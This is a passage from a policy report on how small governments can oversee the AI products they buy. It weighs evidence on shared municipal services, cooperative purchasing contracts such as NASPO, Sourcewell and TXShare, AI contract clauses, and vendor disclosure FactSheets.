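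Advocates of legal duties can answer that a regulator is itself a way to pool capacity. One office checks a vendor for all 64 Colorado counties, taxpayers share the cost, and the vendor can't refuse to answer. The office needs experts, but the counties don't each have to hire their own. On this view, the problem with Colorado's law is that its budget is too small, which a legislature can fix.

A bigger budget wouldn't fix every problem inside a town hall. Maine has banned most government use of facial recognition since 2021. Houlton, a town of about 6,000 people, planned for roughly 50 AI cameras, and the ones it installed had facial recognition built in, according to Forbes. Town employees outside the police watched the footage, as did unidentified people who had been given the password. The town eventually agreed to remove the cameras and delete the data. A law requiring the vendor to ship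 the cameras with facial recognition disabled would have dealt with that problem, but not with the shared password, which was the town's responsibility.

Local testing is the hardest task to put on vendors. In the earlier example, checking the chatbot against the county's heating fund and office addresses cost $3,000, nearly three times the $1,080 a year the county pays for the chatbot. A vendor that had to do this for every customer would either raise the price or stop selling to small counties. So the law can make vendors do general testing, but much of the local work still falls to the buyer. Colorado's law also requires organisations that use these systems to offer people a review of decisions against them, where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the power to overrule the system, so complying takes some of the in-house expertise that small governments lack.

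Buyers can also be at fault, even when the product is good. Arkansas paid $500,000 to settle a case brought by three disabled residents whose home-care benefits it had cut or ended after adopting an automated eligibility tool. As Fergusson explains, they argued that the state had given them neither adequate written notice nor a hearing, both of which are the government's responsibility. Fergusson also warns that contract terms are only as effective as the agencies enforcing them, and advises an agency that can't afford enough oversight to leave the decisions to people. For the invented county, that would mean having a caseworker answer the phone instead of the chatbot.

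### Where the three positions divide

Supporters of pooling, of in-house expertise and of legal duties on vendors would answer these questions differently:

1. Do small governments that share a service pay less for it, or get a better one?
2. Does buying jointly win lower prices or stronger contract terms than a small government would get alone?
3. Can a buyer tell from a vendor's answers on a shared form, or from other governments' ratings, whether a system works?
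4. Can small regulators rely on one expert evaluation done for all of them, and how much expertise must each of them keep?
5. If a system passes a test in one place, will it work in another?
6. Can an evaluator judge a product fairly when the vendor is paying for the evaluation?
7. When many governments adopt the same standard, does it become the least they demand or the most?
8. Does help from a state leave small governments better able to oversee AI, and does it last after the money or the officials behind it have gone?

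## What shared services have saved and improved

Small governments have shared refuse collection, tax offices and fire crews for decades, long enough for researchers to study whether sharing saves money. Costs have usually fallen when small governments shared services that need expensive equipment. Sharing office work has saved much less, and researchers found no detectable savings from it in England. Researchers have studied whether sharing improves services far less often, and their findings differ.

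### Small places and higher authorities

*Does inter-municipal cooperation really reduce delivery costs?* (Bel and Sebő, 2018) covers 18 studies of cooperation between municipalities in seven countries. Nine of the studies found savings, two found higher costs, and seven found mixed results or no clear effect. Twelve covered only refuse collection.

The two economists then ran a meta-regression on the 111 estimates published in the 18 studies, treating each estimate as one data point and looking for features associated with savings. They used each estimate's t-value, which is the estimated effect on cost divided by its standard error. A negative t-value means that sharing was cheaper, and a value below about −2 means that chance is an unlikely explanation. The average was −1.27.

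The strongest pattern was that savings were clearer when municipalities handed the service to a higher tier of government, such as a Spanish *comarca* (roughly a county). The t-value was six or seven lower in those cases. That is a very large difference, but this kind of delegation is common in Spain, France and Italy, so the result may partly reflect something else about those countries. Savings were also slightly clearer in smaller places. The t-value was only 0.3 to 1.1 higher for municipalities of 50,000 people than for those of 5,000, depending on the method.

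Studies that found savings seem to have been more likely to be written up, but both patterns remained after a correction for this. A t-value measures how clearly a study detected a saving, not the saving's size, so these results can't be used to estimate how much a county of 30,000 people would save.

A saving on one service may not reach the taxpayer. Allers and de Greef (2018) studied Dutch municipalities from 2005 to 2013. Bel and Sebő report that the study found sharing cut the cost of tax collection and raised the cost of refuse collection, with no saving in total municipal spending. Gori, Lattarulo and colleagues (2025), in *Does inter-municipal cooperation affect spending vs output?*, found that Italian municipalities spent less per resident on the services they shared and more on those they still ran alone, while output stayed the same in both. The fall was bigger than the rise, so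 some of the saving remained.

### Twelve services in New York State

The broadest American evidence comes from Aldag, Warner and Bel's *It depends on what you share* (2019). In 2013 they surveyed all 1,607 local governments in New York State outside New York City, and 58% replied. They matched the answers to the state's cost records for 1996 to 2016 and compared costs between governments that shared a service and those that ran it alone, allowing for population, density and whether the place was a city. The table shows their estimates, converted to percentages, and what the sharing governments reported.

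| Service | Cost where shared | Sharers reporting savings | Sharers reporting better quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 77% lower | 57% | 57% |
| Libraries | 45% lower | 47% | 60% |
| Solid waste | 30% lower | 70% | 58% |
| Sewers | 28% lower | 45% | 53% |
| Roads and highways | 12% lower | 72% | 63% |
| Fire | No clear difference | 51% | 61% |
| Ambulance | No clear difference | 50% | 66% |
| Water | No clear difference | 50% | 57% |
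| Youth recreation | No clear difference | 55% | 65% |
| Economic development | No clear difference | 39% | 59% |
| Planning and zoning | 55% higher | 58% | 63% |
| Services for the elderly | 110% higher | 36% | 67% |

The police figure is too large to be a saving from sharing. Patrols usually stay local, and the places that cooperate formally share things like detectives and emergency dispatch, which can hardly make up three-quarters of a police budget. The places that share probably already had smaller forces. The survey recorded sharing only once, so the study can't compare a government before and after it shared. For libraries, the study counts only local spending, but the state subsidises the regional bodies that organise the sharing. The savings on solid waste and sewers stopped being statistically significant once Aldag and colleagues controlled for how many services each government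 provided. The figure for roads is the easiest to believe, because it is modest and highway departments often just lend each other equipment, which costs very little to organise.

Both planning and services for the elderly cost more when shared, and the gap widened over the twenty years. New York encourages small places to share these services in order to offer more of them, so the extra money may have bought more service. It may also have paid for meetings, and the cost records don't show how much went to each. More than half of the governments that shared planning believed it had saved them money, perhaps because they compared the cost with what they would have paid for the same service alone.

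### Back offices in England

From the mid-2000s, British governments urged councils to set up shared service centres, where one office handles work such as payroll, IT or legal advice for several councils. Elston and Dixon (2017), in *The Effect of Shared Service Centers on Administrative Intensity*, measured the proportion of resources that more than 300 English councils used for administration from 2008 to 2016. On most measures the proportion fell slightly, but no more in councils that shared a lot than in those that shared little. Dixon and Elston (2019), in *Should councils collaborate?*, found no significant benefit from sharing tax collection either.

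The Blavatnik School of Government's *Austerity in English local government* summarises research which found that sharing labour-intensive professional work was associated with slightly higher administrative spending. Overseeing AI includes work of this kind, such as reviewing contracts and reading chatbot transcripts.

Reformers in British central government had expected much larger savings, forecasting 25–40% from sharing back offices. Elston and Dixon also cite a 2014 survey of 72 American public service organisations, which had expected to save 11% on average but reported saving 3.5%. Half reported no savings or higher costs. Managers of the shared centres estimated larger savings than their customers did, which is a reason for caution about any pool's account of its own success.

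### Slower decisions on housing benefit

The study closest to the county's problem is about deciding who gets help with the rent. *The effect of inter-municipal cooperation on social assistance programs* (Elston, Bel and Wang, 2024) examined 314 English councils between 2009 and 2019. In that period, 80 of them began administering housing benefit jointly with other councils. The researchers matched these councils to similar ones that hadn't merged the work, and compared how each group changed.

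Administrative costs jumped in the year of the merger. They came down afterwards, but the merged councils never achieved a clear saving, and small councils did no better than large ones. New claims took 1.6 days longer to decide, on an average of 21 days. Updates to existing claims, such as a change in income, took about 17% longer. The councils identified more overpayments, a sign of less accurate decisions, and the independent ombudsman upheld more complaints against them. Most of these declines in quality faded after two years, although total complaints stayed higher. The merged councils did not end up better than the councils that stayed alone on any measure of quality.

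Partnerships whose members had more varied claimants did worse on most measures. Local testing may have the same problem, since a shared analyst would have to learn how every member's heating fund works.

Sharing may still help in a crisis. Elston and Bel (2023), in *Does inter-municipal collaboration improve public service resilience?*, studied housing benefit in 187 English councils during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Accuracy suffered less in councils that shared the work than in those that didn't, but speed was no different. Guelmamen, Garcia and Mayol (2025), in *Inter-municipal cooperation in drinking water supply*, found that cooperation was associated with higher prices, but also with less leakage and cleaner water.

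### Why the results differ

Economies of scale eventually run out, because once a refuse lorry is full every day, adding another town means buying another lorry. Aldag and colleagues cite a 1978 study that put the limit for refuse collection at about 50,000 people, and Bel and Sebő cite a Dutch study that put it at about 60,000 for tax departments. The typical council in the housing benefit study had around 137,000 residents, so most had little left to gain from sharing. *If it ain't broke* (2023) similarly concludes that members of English partnerships had used up their economies of scale before they joined.

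Coordination also costs money, and it costs more as partners multiply. In the earlier example, each county paid its share of a $60,000 evaluation plus $3,000 for its own local check. Suppose that dealing with each other member also takes one hour a year, worth $50. Each county then pays

60,000/N + 3,000 + 50 × (N − 1)

where N is the number of counties. The cost per county falls until there are about 35 members, when it is roughly $6,400, and then it rises. With 300 members it is $18,150. If all 300 hand the work to a single body and each spends ten hours a year dealing with that body alone, the cost drops to $3,700.

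This is one reason to expect savings from delegating to a higher tier of government. Another, from Bel and Sebő, is that when several municipalities jointly supervise one provider, each is tempted to leave the supervising to the others. In Norwegian fire services, the savings from contracts between municipalities shrank as the number of partners grew, which fits this explanation.

How easily a service's results can be measured also matters, though the evidence is confusing. Economists call the expense of making and policing an agreement its transaction costs, and these should be high when results are hard to measure. Bel and Sebő found no clear link between a service's transaction costs and its savings. On one of the two rating scales they tried, services whose contracts are hard to manage showed clearer savings, a result they call preliminary. Elston and colleagues, however, say the published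 version of the same analysis, which covers 30 studies, found savings mainly where transaction costs were limited.

Savings on a service that is hard to measure may come from a fall in quality that nobody recorded. Elston and colleagues raise the possibility that unmeasured cuts in quality account for some of the savings in the literature. Bel and Sebő had to leave quality out because there was so little evidence on it.

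### Where AI oversight would fall

General AI testing has a high fixed cost and seems similar to the services that got cheaper when governments shared them. The studies of refuse and roads suggest that sharing it should also save money, especially if one body runs the tests and members don't have to negotiate each one.

Local testing and monitoring are more like housing benefit. If a county uses ten AI systems, and each takes 40 hours to review and two hours a month to monitor, the work takes 640 hours in the first year, about a third of an analyst's working time. Three counties would keep one analyst busy, and adding a fourth would soon require a second analyst. Sharing this work among more than a handful of neighbours would therefore save little more, while the cost per county of the shared test would keep falling as many more joined. It might make sense for a county to join a small pool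 for local testing and monitoring and a much larger one for the shared test.

Contract terms can be partly shared. English benefit managers told Elston and colleagues that a partnership could interpret a new law once and copy the result across all its members. A clause on chatbot logs should be as easy to copy, but a lawyer would still have to fit it to each county's existing contracts.

For most small governments, the main benefit of pooling AI oversight is having the service at all, rather than saving money. The studies of refuse and back offices compare sharing a service with running it alone, and very few small counties review AI alone. A county that joins a pool will probably see its costs rise, as New York's governments did with planning, but it gets access to scarce specialists. One English manager said that cooperation brought specialists "you couldn't afford to pay for … on your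 own". A pool is also less likely to lose all its trained staff at once. The trained caseworker in the earlier example had a 15% chance of leaving each year. If three analysts each have the same chance and decide independently, the chance that all three leave in one year is about 0.3%.

The hardest part is knowing whether the pool works well. Officials had recorded processing days, overpayments and upheld complaints for every council, so Elston and colleagues could see that housing benefit administration got worse. A shared AI office would produce judgments, such as "don't buy this", and its mistakes might surface years later or never. If it took on too many counties and its analysts began to skim the transcripts, the cost per county would fall, which would look like a success in a study of spending. Members could guard against this by slipping known wrong answers into the transcripts and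 counting how many the analysts caught. Almost all the research on shared services measures spending on routine work, and none of the studies here measures the quality of judgments like a decision to reject a product. Even the housing benefit study, which comes closest, had no figures on people who received less than they were owed.

Elston and colleagues think AI could conceivably strengthen the case for merging benefit offices in time, because the software would need more investment than many councils could afford and would replace some of the labour. Councils would then share the AI systems themselves, and the shared office would have to check them.

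### LOGIS, an IT department with many owners

Minnesota municipalities have shared IT services through Local Government Information Systems (LOGIS) since 1972. It began because computing was too expensive for local governments to manage well alone. According to LOGIS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it is a separate government body created under the state's joint powers law. *Minnesota consortium finds sharing*, an article from LOGIS's third decade, reported 24 member cities and agencies, which joined by signing a joint-powers agreement. Every member may have a seat on the board that controls LOGIS, which includes police chiefs, city managers and finance directors.

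LOGIS's *Best-In-Class IT Services for Local MN Governments* lists the work members can hand over: planning, buying hardware and software, installation, daily monitoring and maintenance, and technical support. The software comes from national vendors such as Oracle and CentralSquare and covers finance, personnel, public safety and permits. Members share the costs, help choose products and can join a working group for each application. LOGIS advertises lower prices than most local governments could get by themselves, but that is a seller's claim.

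LOGIS members still have security duties of their own. LOGIS's *Member Security Policy 2024* (2023), which it wrote with its members, requires each member to install critical security patches within three weeks, review all its user accounts at least once a year, and tell LOGIS when an employee with access leaves. If a member's problems threaten the others, LOGIS can cut off that member's service until the problems are fixed. Even after fifty years of pooling, a town therefore still needs someone who understands its systems.

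LOGIS doesn't appear to vet AI for its members. The security policy has sections on passwords, physical security, vendors' remote access and audits, but none on AI. It recommends but doesn't require that members document and formally approve changes to their networks. A county would need a similar practice to catch a chatbot added in a routine update. The League of Minnesota Cities offers cities a model AI policy and updated its guidance in October 2026. The guidance advises, for example, that a clerk review any minutes AI helped draft.

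Adding an AI reviewer to a body like LOGIS would be fairly easy. LOGIS already buys and monitors software for its members, and its working groups include people who use each product every day and could recognise a wrong answer. One reviewer could read a vendor's update notice for all members. But the reviewer wouldn't see the free chatbot an employee uses in a browser, or the subscription a supervisor bought with a purchasing card. LOGIS would also be judging products it had helped choose, and an unfavourable review would mean telling its own board that the members had bought the wrong thing.

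## What joint purchasing does to price and contract terms

A county that doesn't belong to a shared IT body like LOGIS can still order from a cooperative contract and let another government choose its software. The county saves months of work but accepts prices and terms it didn't help negotiate.

### One competition, many orders

Sourcewell, a public cooperative that the Minnesota legislature created, runs competitive bidding on behalf of governments, schools and nonprofits across the United States and Canada. It publishes a request for proposals and scores each bid out of 1,000 points, with price counting for 40% (Sourcewell, 2026). It then signs one or more winners to a master agreement that sets the legal terms for everyone who buys later.

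Other governments then join. In NASPO ValuePoint, the purchasing programme of the National Association of State Procurement Officials, one "lead state" negotiates the master agreement. Each state that joins signs a participating addendum, a short document that accepts the agreement and may change parts of it. Joining can take little effort. TXShare, the cooperative purchasing programme of the North Central Texas Council of Governments, asks a county to sign one agreement, which covers all TXShare contracts and never needs renewing, according to its *Membership* page.

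Finally, the county asks a vendor for a quote and signs an order. Some programmes leave the price to this step. *DIR Contract No. DIR-CPO-6246*, between the Texas Department of Information Resources and a technology firm, directs customers to negotiate their own prices.

Buyers usually pay no fee to take part, because the programme charges the vendor a percentage of each sale. The Texas contract sets this fee at 0.75%. Law Insider's *Common use of Administrative Fee Clause in Contracts* collects Sourcewell's fee clauses, which often set the rate between 1% and 2%. These clauses require the vendor to include the fee in its price and forbid it to bill the buyer separately, so the buyer pays the fee through the price.

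Funding a programme through a fee on sales lets the poorest county join, but it pays for very little testing of cheap products. The invented county's chatbot costs $1,080 a year, so a 2% fee brings in $21.60, and a programme would need about 2,800 such customers to cover one $60,000 evaluation. Kim and Kesari put the median value of a state AI contract at about $1 million, and three sales of that size would cover the same evaluation. The fee also gives a programme a reason to sign up as many vendors as possible, since it earns nothing from a product it turns down.

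### Who would ask for AI terms?

Someone could add AI protections at any of the four stages, but each has an obstacle.

| Stage | Who could add AI terms | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals | The lead body | It pays for the drafting, and most of the benefit goes to others |
| Master agreement | The lead body and the vendor | The vendor has already won and prefers its usual terms |
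| Joining | Each state, or a large county | Many programmes offer only a short standard form |
| Order | The county | One small order gives the vendor little reason to agree |

The first stage is the best time to ask for better terms, because the vendors are still competing. Suppose a good clause on chatbot logs and notice of updates takes $5,000 of a lawyer's time. If 300 counties use it, the cost is about $17 per county. But the lead body pays the full $5,000, and if it doesn't run a benefits office, it gets nothing from the clause. The invented county has a strong reason to want the clause but almost no way to get it, which helps explain why cities that piggyback seldom reopen the contract.

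### Does buying together lower the price?

The best evidence that central purchasing helps weak buyers comes from Italy, where a national agency called Consip negotiates deals that public bodies can use. In *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (2009), Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti compared what Italian public bodies paid for standardised goods and found that some consistently paid more than others for equivalent items. Ministries and other parts of the central administration paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies such as universities.

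The economists wanted to know whether officials overpaid because they gained from it, for example through bribes, or because they lacked skill or had to follow cumbersome rules. Consip's deals helped to separate the two causes, since a corrupt official would avoid a deal that offered no personal gain, while an overworked one would welcome it. The economists attributed 83% of the waste to lack of skill or cumbersome rules, based on how public bodies behaved when a deal was available. A central deal should most help buyers such as a three-person IT office that overpays because it has no time to shop around.

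Pooling helps less when there are few sellers. In *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries* (2021), Pierre Dubois, Yassine Lefouili and Stéphane Straub studied sales of forty important drugs in seven such countries. They found that centralised public purchasing led to much lower prices, but the reduction was smaller where fewer firms supplied the market. Buyers bargain mainly by threatening to go elsewhere, and even a very large buyer can't do that when only one firm makes the drug.

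Both studies cover goods that buyers can compare easily. Boxes of printer paper differ little, and a generic drug has to contain the right active ingredient. If a pool negotiated 25% off a chatbot that gave twice as many wrong answers, a study of prices would still count the discount as a saving.

The number of sellers in AI depends on which part of the product the pool is bargaining over. Dozens of firms sell chatbots and assistants to local governments, so a pool should be able to push their prices down. But many of these firms build on a much larger company's model. In May 2026, Santa Ana, California, licensed an assistant from Madison AI to help officials and staff search the city's decisions, agendas and codes. The City of Santa Ana's *Knowledge Assistant Licensing Agreement* (2026) lets the annual fee rise in proportion to any increase in Microsoft's prices for the underlying software.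 Otherwise the fee stays the same, with no provision for a cut. Thirty cities could perhaps bargain down Madison AI's margin, but they would have much less influence over Microsoft or over the maker of a case-management system that already holds their records.

Another weakness of most cooperative contracts in bargaining is that they don't guarantee the vendor any volume. In a joint solicitation, several governments add up what they need and commit to buying it together. In piggybacking, which is more common, later buyers make no such commitment. Brunette (2025), in *Streamlining public procurement through cooperative purchasing*, notes that vendors offer smaller discounts as a result. Thirty counties would therefore have far more leverage with the chatbot's vendor if they committed to buying it together.

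Programmes report large savings. Texas DIR estimated, in a report required by state law, that its cooperative contracts saved customers about $216 million in the 2019 financial year. This is the programme's own figure, and people who run shared services have tended to see larger savings than their customers do. Brunette also reports that some critics think cooperative purchasing is more about convenience than cost, while others worry that companies paid out of each contract will make taxpayers pay more.

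The discount hardly matters for cheap AI products. A 25% discount on the chatbot would save the county $270 a year, while checking it locally would cost $3,000. Joint purchasing helps more by saving time. The leaders of Civic Marketplace, a company that runs a purchasing website for governments, told Brunette that an ordinary purchase takes six to nine months and that their platform can cut this by up to 60%. A three-person office could use the time saved to test the product, but the purchasing process doesn't require testing.

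### Checking the "four in five" claim

Fergusson collected 621 state contracts for AI and other automated decision systems by requesting records in 27 states and Washington, D.C., and searching contract databases in all 50 states. Kim and Kesari write that more than four in five of them came through NASPO ValuePoint, and they use the figure to show how far one weak contract can spread. Fergusson published the collection in September 2023, so it misses most of the generative AI governments have bought since.

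Fergusson's report says only that "many" of the 621 are products of cooperative purchasing. In its table of contracts, 70 of the 73 entries for the first five states in the alphabet are cooperative agreements, most of them with Utah as the lead state. Utah has started many of NASPO's agreements. But those 70 entries cover only 19 different products, because the table repeats agreements under each state that can use them.

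An entry also doesn't mean that a state bought the product. The table gives the same cost, $2,372,080, for chatbots from the company Aisera in Alabama, Alaska, Arizona and California. Where a cooperative agreement had no fixed total, Fergusson estimated the most it could cost if every participating state bought everything on offer. The count of contracts is therefore closer to a count of what states could buy.

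Cooperative purchasing looks much smaller when measured in dollars. Fergusson valued the cooperative agreements at over $184 million, about a quarter of the $720 million total. The consulting firm Deloitte made over $410 million from unemployment systems that at least eight states bought without competition during the pandemic. These totals are rough, and the table appears to list the same $121 million Arizona contract twice. Still, they suggest that cooperative contracts mostly cover smaller AI products, the kind a small county is likely to buy.

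### What the contracts contain

In a more recent analysis of their own, published in June 2026, Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. Of these provisions, 77% were boilerplate, such as clauses on who pays for legal claims and what happens in a natural disaster. Another 5.3% dealt with transparency, such as rights to audit the vendor, 3.0% with cybersecurity, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability, including tests for bias. The average contract had about 18 provisions, roughly one of them on transparency. There was fewer than one provision on fairness or accountability for every two contracts.

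These percentages look worse than they are, because every contract needs boilerplate. A contract with one excellent clause on testing and forty on insurance and payment would also score 2.4%. A bigger gap is that Kim and Kesari don't compare cooperative contracts with those that a government negotiated alone. Their results show that AI terms are scarce, but not that joint purchasing is the cause.

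States that negotiate alone can do badly too, as Michigan did with MiDAS, the system that wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud. Michigan later replaced it with a system from Deloitte. Fergusson considers the new contract an improvement because Deloitte must deposit its source code with a third party, which can check the code against the software at the state's request and expense. Kim and Kesari consider both contracts deficient because neither meaningfully provides for bias testing or independent performance audits. Their argument is stronger, because source code can show how a rule works, but someone has to check a sample of the system's accusations to find out how many people it wrongly accuses.

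Fergusson does compare one cooperative clause with one a state negotiated itself. The NASPO master agreement covering Aisera allows the vendor to look at a government's data only for a few purposes, such as fixing a fault. Fergusson notes that an AI system also produces new data by drawing inferences, and that this clause doesn't settle who owns them. The county's system, for example, might infer that a resident who asks about late rent is close to losing her home. Illinois, in its contract with Thomson Reuters, secured ownership of all the work the vendor produced, which appears to cover inferences.

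This is only one pair of clauses, and Illinois is a far more important customer than a county of 30,000 people. Without the cooperative contract, the hypothetical county would probably accept the vendor's standard terms, and the NASPO clause may well be better than those. A cooperative contract can therefore give a small county better protection than it would get alone, but worse than a large state would insist on. Nobody appears to have measured either difference.

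The terms the lead body writes tend to stay in force for years. Kim and Kesari found that the average contract in Fergusson's collection ran for seven years, and they warn that governments lose most of their leverage over terms after signing.

Governments that buy through the same contract may share little beyond its price and terms, as Santa Ana's contract with Madison AI shows. An appendix lets other governments buy on the same terms if the vendor agrees. Each of them signs its own agreement and handles its own disputes, and Santa Ana accepts no responsibility for them. Within two months of each new agreement, the vendor must tell Santa Ana who joined, what they bought and what it cost, but it doesn't have to report faults. If thirty cities joined and the vendor's assistant misquoted fees in all of them, this arrangement would not alert each city to the errors in the others.

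### Two AI catalogues

In 2025, TXShare and Civic Marketplace announced two AI contracts that governments anywhere in the country can use. One has 35 suppliers of consultancy, and the other has 42 suppliers of AI products. TXShare said buyers would no longer need to vet suppliers or evaluate complex AI products themselves. Todd Little, who directs the council of governments behind the programme, complained that other cooperative contracts "seem to reward participation over discernment". He pointed out that his programme had chosen 77 of 108 bids.

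That is a success rate of 71%. Suppose half of the 108 bidders, or 54, offered something a county could rely on. Even if TXShare had picked all 54, the other 23 winners, or 30% of the list, would have been unreliable. The list would be more reliable than the open market, but a county would still have to check any product it chose.

The announcement describes the winners as chosen for "quality, security, and alignment with civic values" but doesn't explain how anyone measured them or mention any product tests. TXShare's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Solutions for Public Sector Entities* page records that the council's board authorised the contract and lists a second category for "other ancillary goods or services". The suppliers include Citibot, which makes chatbots for local governments. The award shows that Citibot's bid satisfied TXShare, but a county would still need to find out how often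 the chatbot gives the wrong deadline for an appeal.

TXShare also has a contract, running to April 2031, for software that helps governments manage their AI. In June, NCTCOG's *New Agreement Gives Local Governments Access to 500+ Cooperative Purchasing Contracts* (2026) announced an agreement that lets buyers use hundreds of contracts through a single framework. The hypothetical county could therefore, within days, buy both the chatbot and a tool to track it without anyone on its staff trying either.

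Sourcewell makes more modest claims for its AI marketplace. Glass, the technology company that built it, announced its launch in April 2026 and issued a correction the next day calling it a pilot. According to its flyer, Sourcewell asks participants to attend an introductory session of up to an hour, complete two short surveys and join a discussion. Sourcewell's *Join our AI Marketplace Pilot* says they don't have to buy anything. Glass is still a small channel for government purchasing. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that it had handled about $15.2 million in government purchases since 2020, for at least 125 public agencies.

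*New pilot helps cities procure AI cooperatively* (Andrews, 2026) reports that everything in the marketplace comes from contracts Sourcewell had already awarded. The vetting therefore consists of Sourcewell's usual scoring. Apart from price, its published criteria include a bidder's finances, the range of its products, its ability to sell and deliver them, and its marketing plan. Bidders are also scored on meeting the requirements of the particular request, where Sourcewell could demand error rates or test results. But the general criteria are not specific to AI and do not include accuracy.

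Other cooperatives use similar criteria. EPIC6, a Texas school cooperative unrelated to the privacy group EPIC, asked for AI bids in 2025. According to HigherGov's summary of the notice, *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2025), bidders needed at least 70 points on criteria such as price, reputation, quality, long-term cost and past relationships with members. Washington, D.C., which buys for itself, has written an *AI Procurement Handbook* with a section on system management and oversight, separate from those on technical capability and past performance.

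Glass has added tools that let buyers search and compare products by features, ask questions about Sourcewell's contracts in plain English, and get a ranked list of suppliers based on their goals, budget and timetable. The ranking draws on contract data and on what suppliers offer (Glass, 2026). A county that used it to find a vendor of benefits chatbots would be relying on one AI system to choose another, and nothing in Glass's description suggests that the tool would detect overstated claims about a chatbot's accuracy.

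In 2026, Sourcewell ran a competition specifically for large-scale AI platforms and services, and its *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence* page lists four winners. The agreements last ten years, without extensions, according to HigherGov's *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence* summary. That is a normal length for a cooperative contract but awkward for AI, because governments could still be buying in 2035 on terms from 2026. One government's order can be much shorter, as with Santa Ana, which signed up for one year.

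### Where stronger clauses could come from

Neither Fergusson nor Kim and Kesari identify a cooperative contract with strong AI clauses. The better examples in Fergusson's report come from states that negotiated for themselves, such as Illinois. Kim and Kesari want NASPO to bring states together to write model clauses, which they think would take no more than twelve months. The group could adapt IEEE 3119, a 2025 technical standard for buying AI, and draw on the European Union's model clauses. The new clauses would cover data retention, bias testing, explanations of high-risk decisions and notice of data breaches, and would make renewal depend on meeting performance benchmarks. Vendors would also have to complete a fact sheet to win a contract and again to renew it.

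If NASPO adopted such clauses, every state that joined its contracts would get them, just as joining states now get the gaps. But a clause that makes renewal depend on a 95% accuracy rate is useless if no one measures accuracy, and the programme's fee raises little money for testing cheap products.

TXShare offers to run purchases for local governments where there is a regional need. Without waiting for NASPO, a group of counties could ask it to run one for a benefits chatbot and write the GovAI Coalition's contract addendum into the solicitation. Vendors would have to accept those terms to compete.

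Counties still have some leverage when they place orders under an existing contract. Open Contracting Partnership's checklist, *Best practices in AI procurement*, recommends using NASPO's contracts but also insisting on a short first term, a paid trial, a right to leave with 60 to 90 days' notice, and proof that the product works in a similar agency. One county ordering a $90 chatbot would struggle to get all of these terms. But a master agreement guarantees the vendor no sales, and 42 suppliers compete for the same orders under TXShare's product contract. If thirty counties attached the same page of terms to their orders and bought only from suppliers that accepted it, they could have the bargaining power of a joint solicitation without running a new competition.

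The counties can negotiate only within legal limits. The Texas state contract, for instance, allows changes to what the vendor offers only within the scope of the original request. A page of terms on notice, logs and cancellation would probably be easier to add than a requirement for a new product feature. The thirty counties would also need a purchasing officer to organise them, and they would have to be willing to turn down a supplier that a department head already likes.

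## What shared disclosure forms and peer ratings tell a buyer

A county that picks a benefits chatbot from a cooperative's list still has to find out whether the chatbot is any good. It can check two free sources. Vendors answer questions about their own systems on the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, and officials score the tools they use on a website that New York's counties share. The information is already collected, but each county has to interpret it, and an office with no AI expert may not be able to.

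### What vendors told seven cities

Johnson and colleagues held their 19 interviews between December 2023 and June 2024, while the GovAI Coalition was publishing its first templates. Seven of the eight cities they approached took part, and these covered all four regions of the United States. City staff were wary of strangers, so the researchers started with people they knew and asked for introductions. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, participants described how their city would buy an AI system and what made it difficult. Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves and depended on what vendors would tell them.

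Vendors often left out basic facts unless somebody asked, and staff in cities without AI standards didn't know what to ask. Much of what those staff knew about AI came from sales demonstrations. One purchasing specialist, who felt she was failing at her job, said, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI."

Some vendors refused to complete the FactSheet or the AI questions in a request for proposals, claiming that their answers were intellectual property. Others wouldn't say whether their training data included copyrighted material, or whether they would train their models on the city's own data. Three participants had asked for accuracy figures broken down by group but hadn't received them. The invented county would need these figures to learn whether its chatbot makes more mistakes in Spanish.

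Some vendors gave more useful answers. The maker of an autonomous drone told one city where its system was inaccurate. Without needing statistics, the city wrote its rules of use to keep the drone out of those places.

Performance figures are harder to use. Vendors measured their systems on private data, and no standard tests existed for government uses, so staff couldn't compare one vendor's number with another's. A statistics course would have been of limited help to the privacy specialist who didn't know what counted as a good R-squared. The same model can have a high R-squared on data where outcomes vary widely and a low one where they barely vary, so even an expert would have had to see the data to interpret the figure.

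National governments have had the same difficulty. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) examines the long technical checklists that Canada and Brazil have added to AI purchasing. Purchasing staff can handle the parts about comparing bids and legal requirements, but the parts about training data and privacy take technical expertise, and the paper concludes that there aren't enough experts.

Many purchases bypassed the staff who could have questioned the vendor. In one city, departments such as the police could buy technology without consulting IT, and the IT director often learned of small purchases only afterwards. One employee there had used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor. In other cases, the product had no AI when the city signed the contract. Vendors added AI features long afterwards and refused to let the city opt out. One city stopped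 paying for Zoom because its staff were uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but others couldn't switch off AI features in software they needed every day. A disclosure form that a city sends out with a request for proposals doesn't cover any of these cases.

Other cities could copy the policy of the city that rejected a vendor for calling its performance data proprietary. The policy made reviews compulsory and classed "proprietary" as an unacceptable answer to a basic question about performance, so the director didn't have to interpret a number or win an argument with the department that wanted the product. A clerk could apply the same rule if the policy gave the clerk the power to reject a product.

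### Thirty-nine completed forms

The GovAI Coalition began because vendors wouldn't answer San José's questions, and it uses its *FactSheet for AI Systems* to put the same questions to all vendors. The form has them state their performance metrics and current results, describe their test data, list the conditions in which the system does badly, and say whether the buyer may read any independent study of its accuracy or bias, but they can write whatever they like in reply.

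*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the 39 completed FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. Some were public and others had restricted access. Two researchers scored each form separately, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a score. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, which awards one point for little or no relevant information, two for partial information and three for substantial detail. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

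The researchers scored the forms as experts would, because they knew that purchasing staff might not be able to judge the technical claims. A low score therefore means that even a specialist would learn little from the answer, but a county clerk may not learn much from an answer that scored well either.

Vendors did best at explaining what their systems were for, with 16 of the 39 getting full marks. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images", and another that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Vendors' answers about their own governance of AI were also thin, with some boxes left blank and some links broken.

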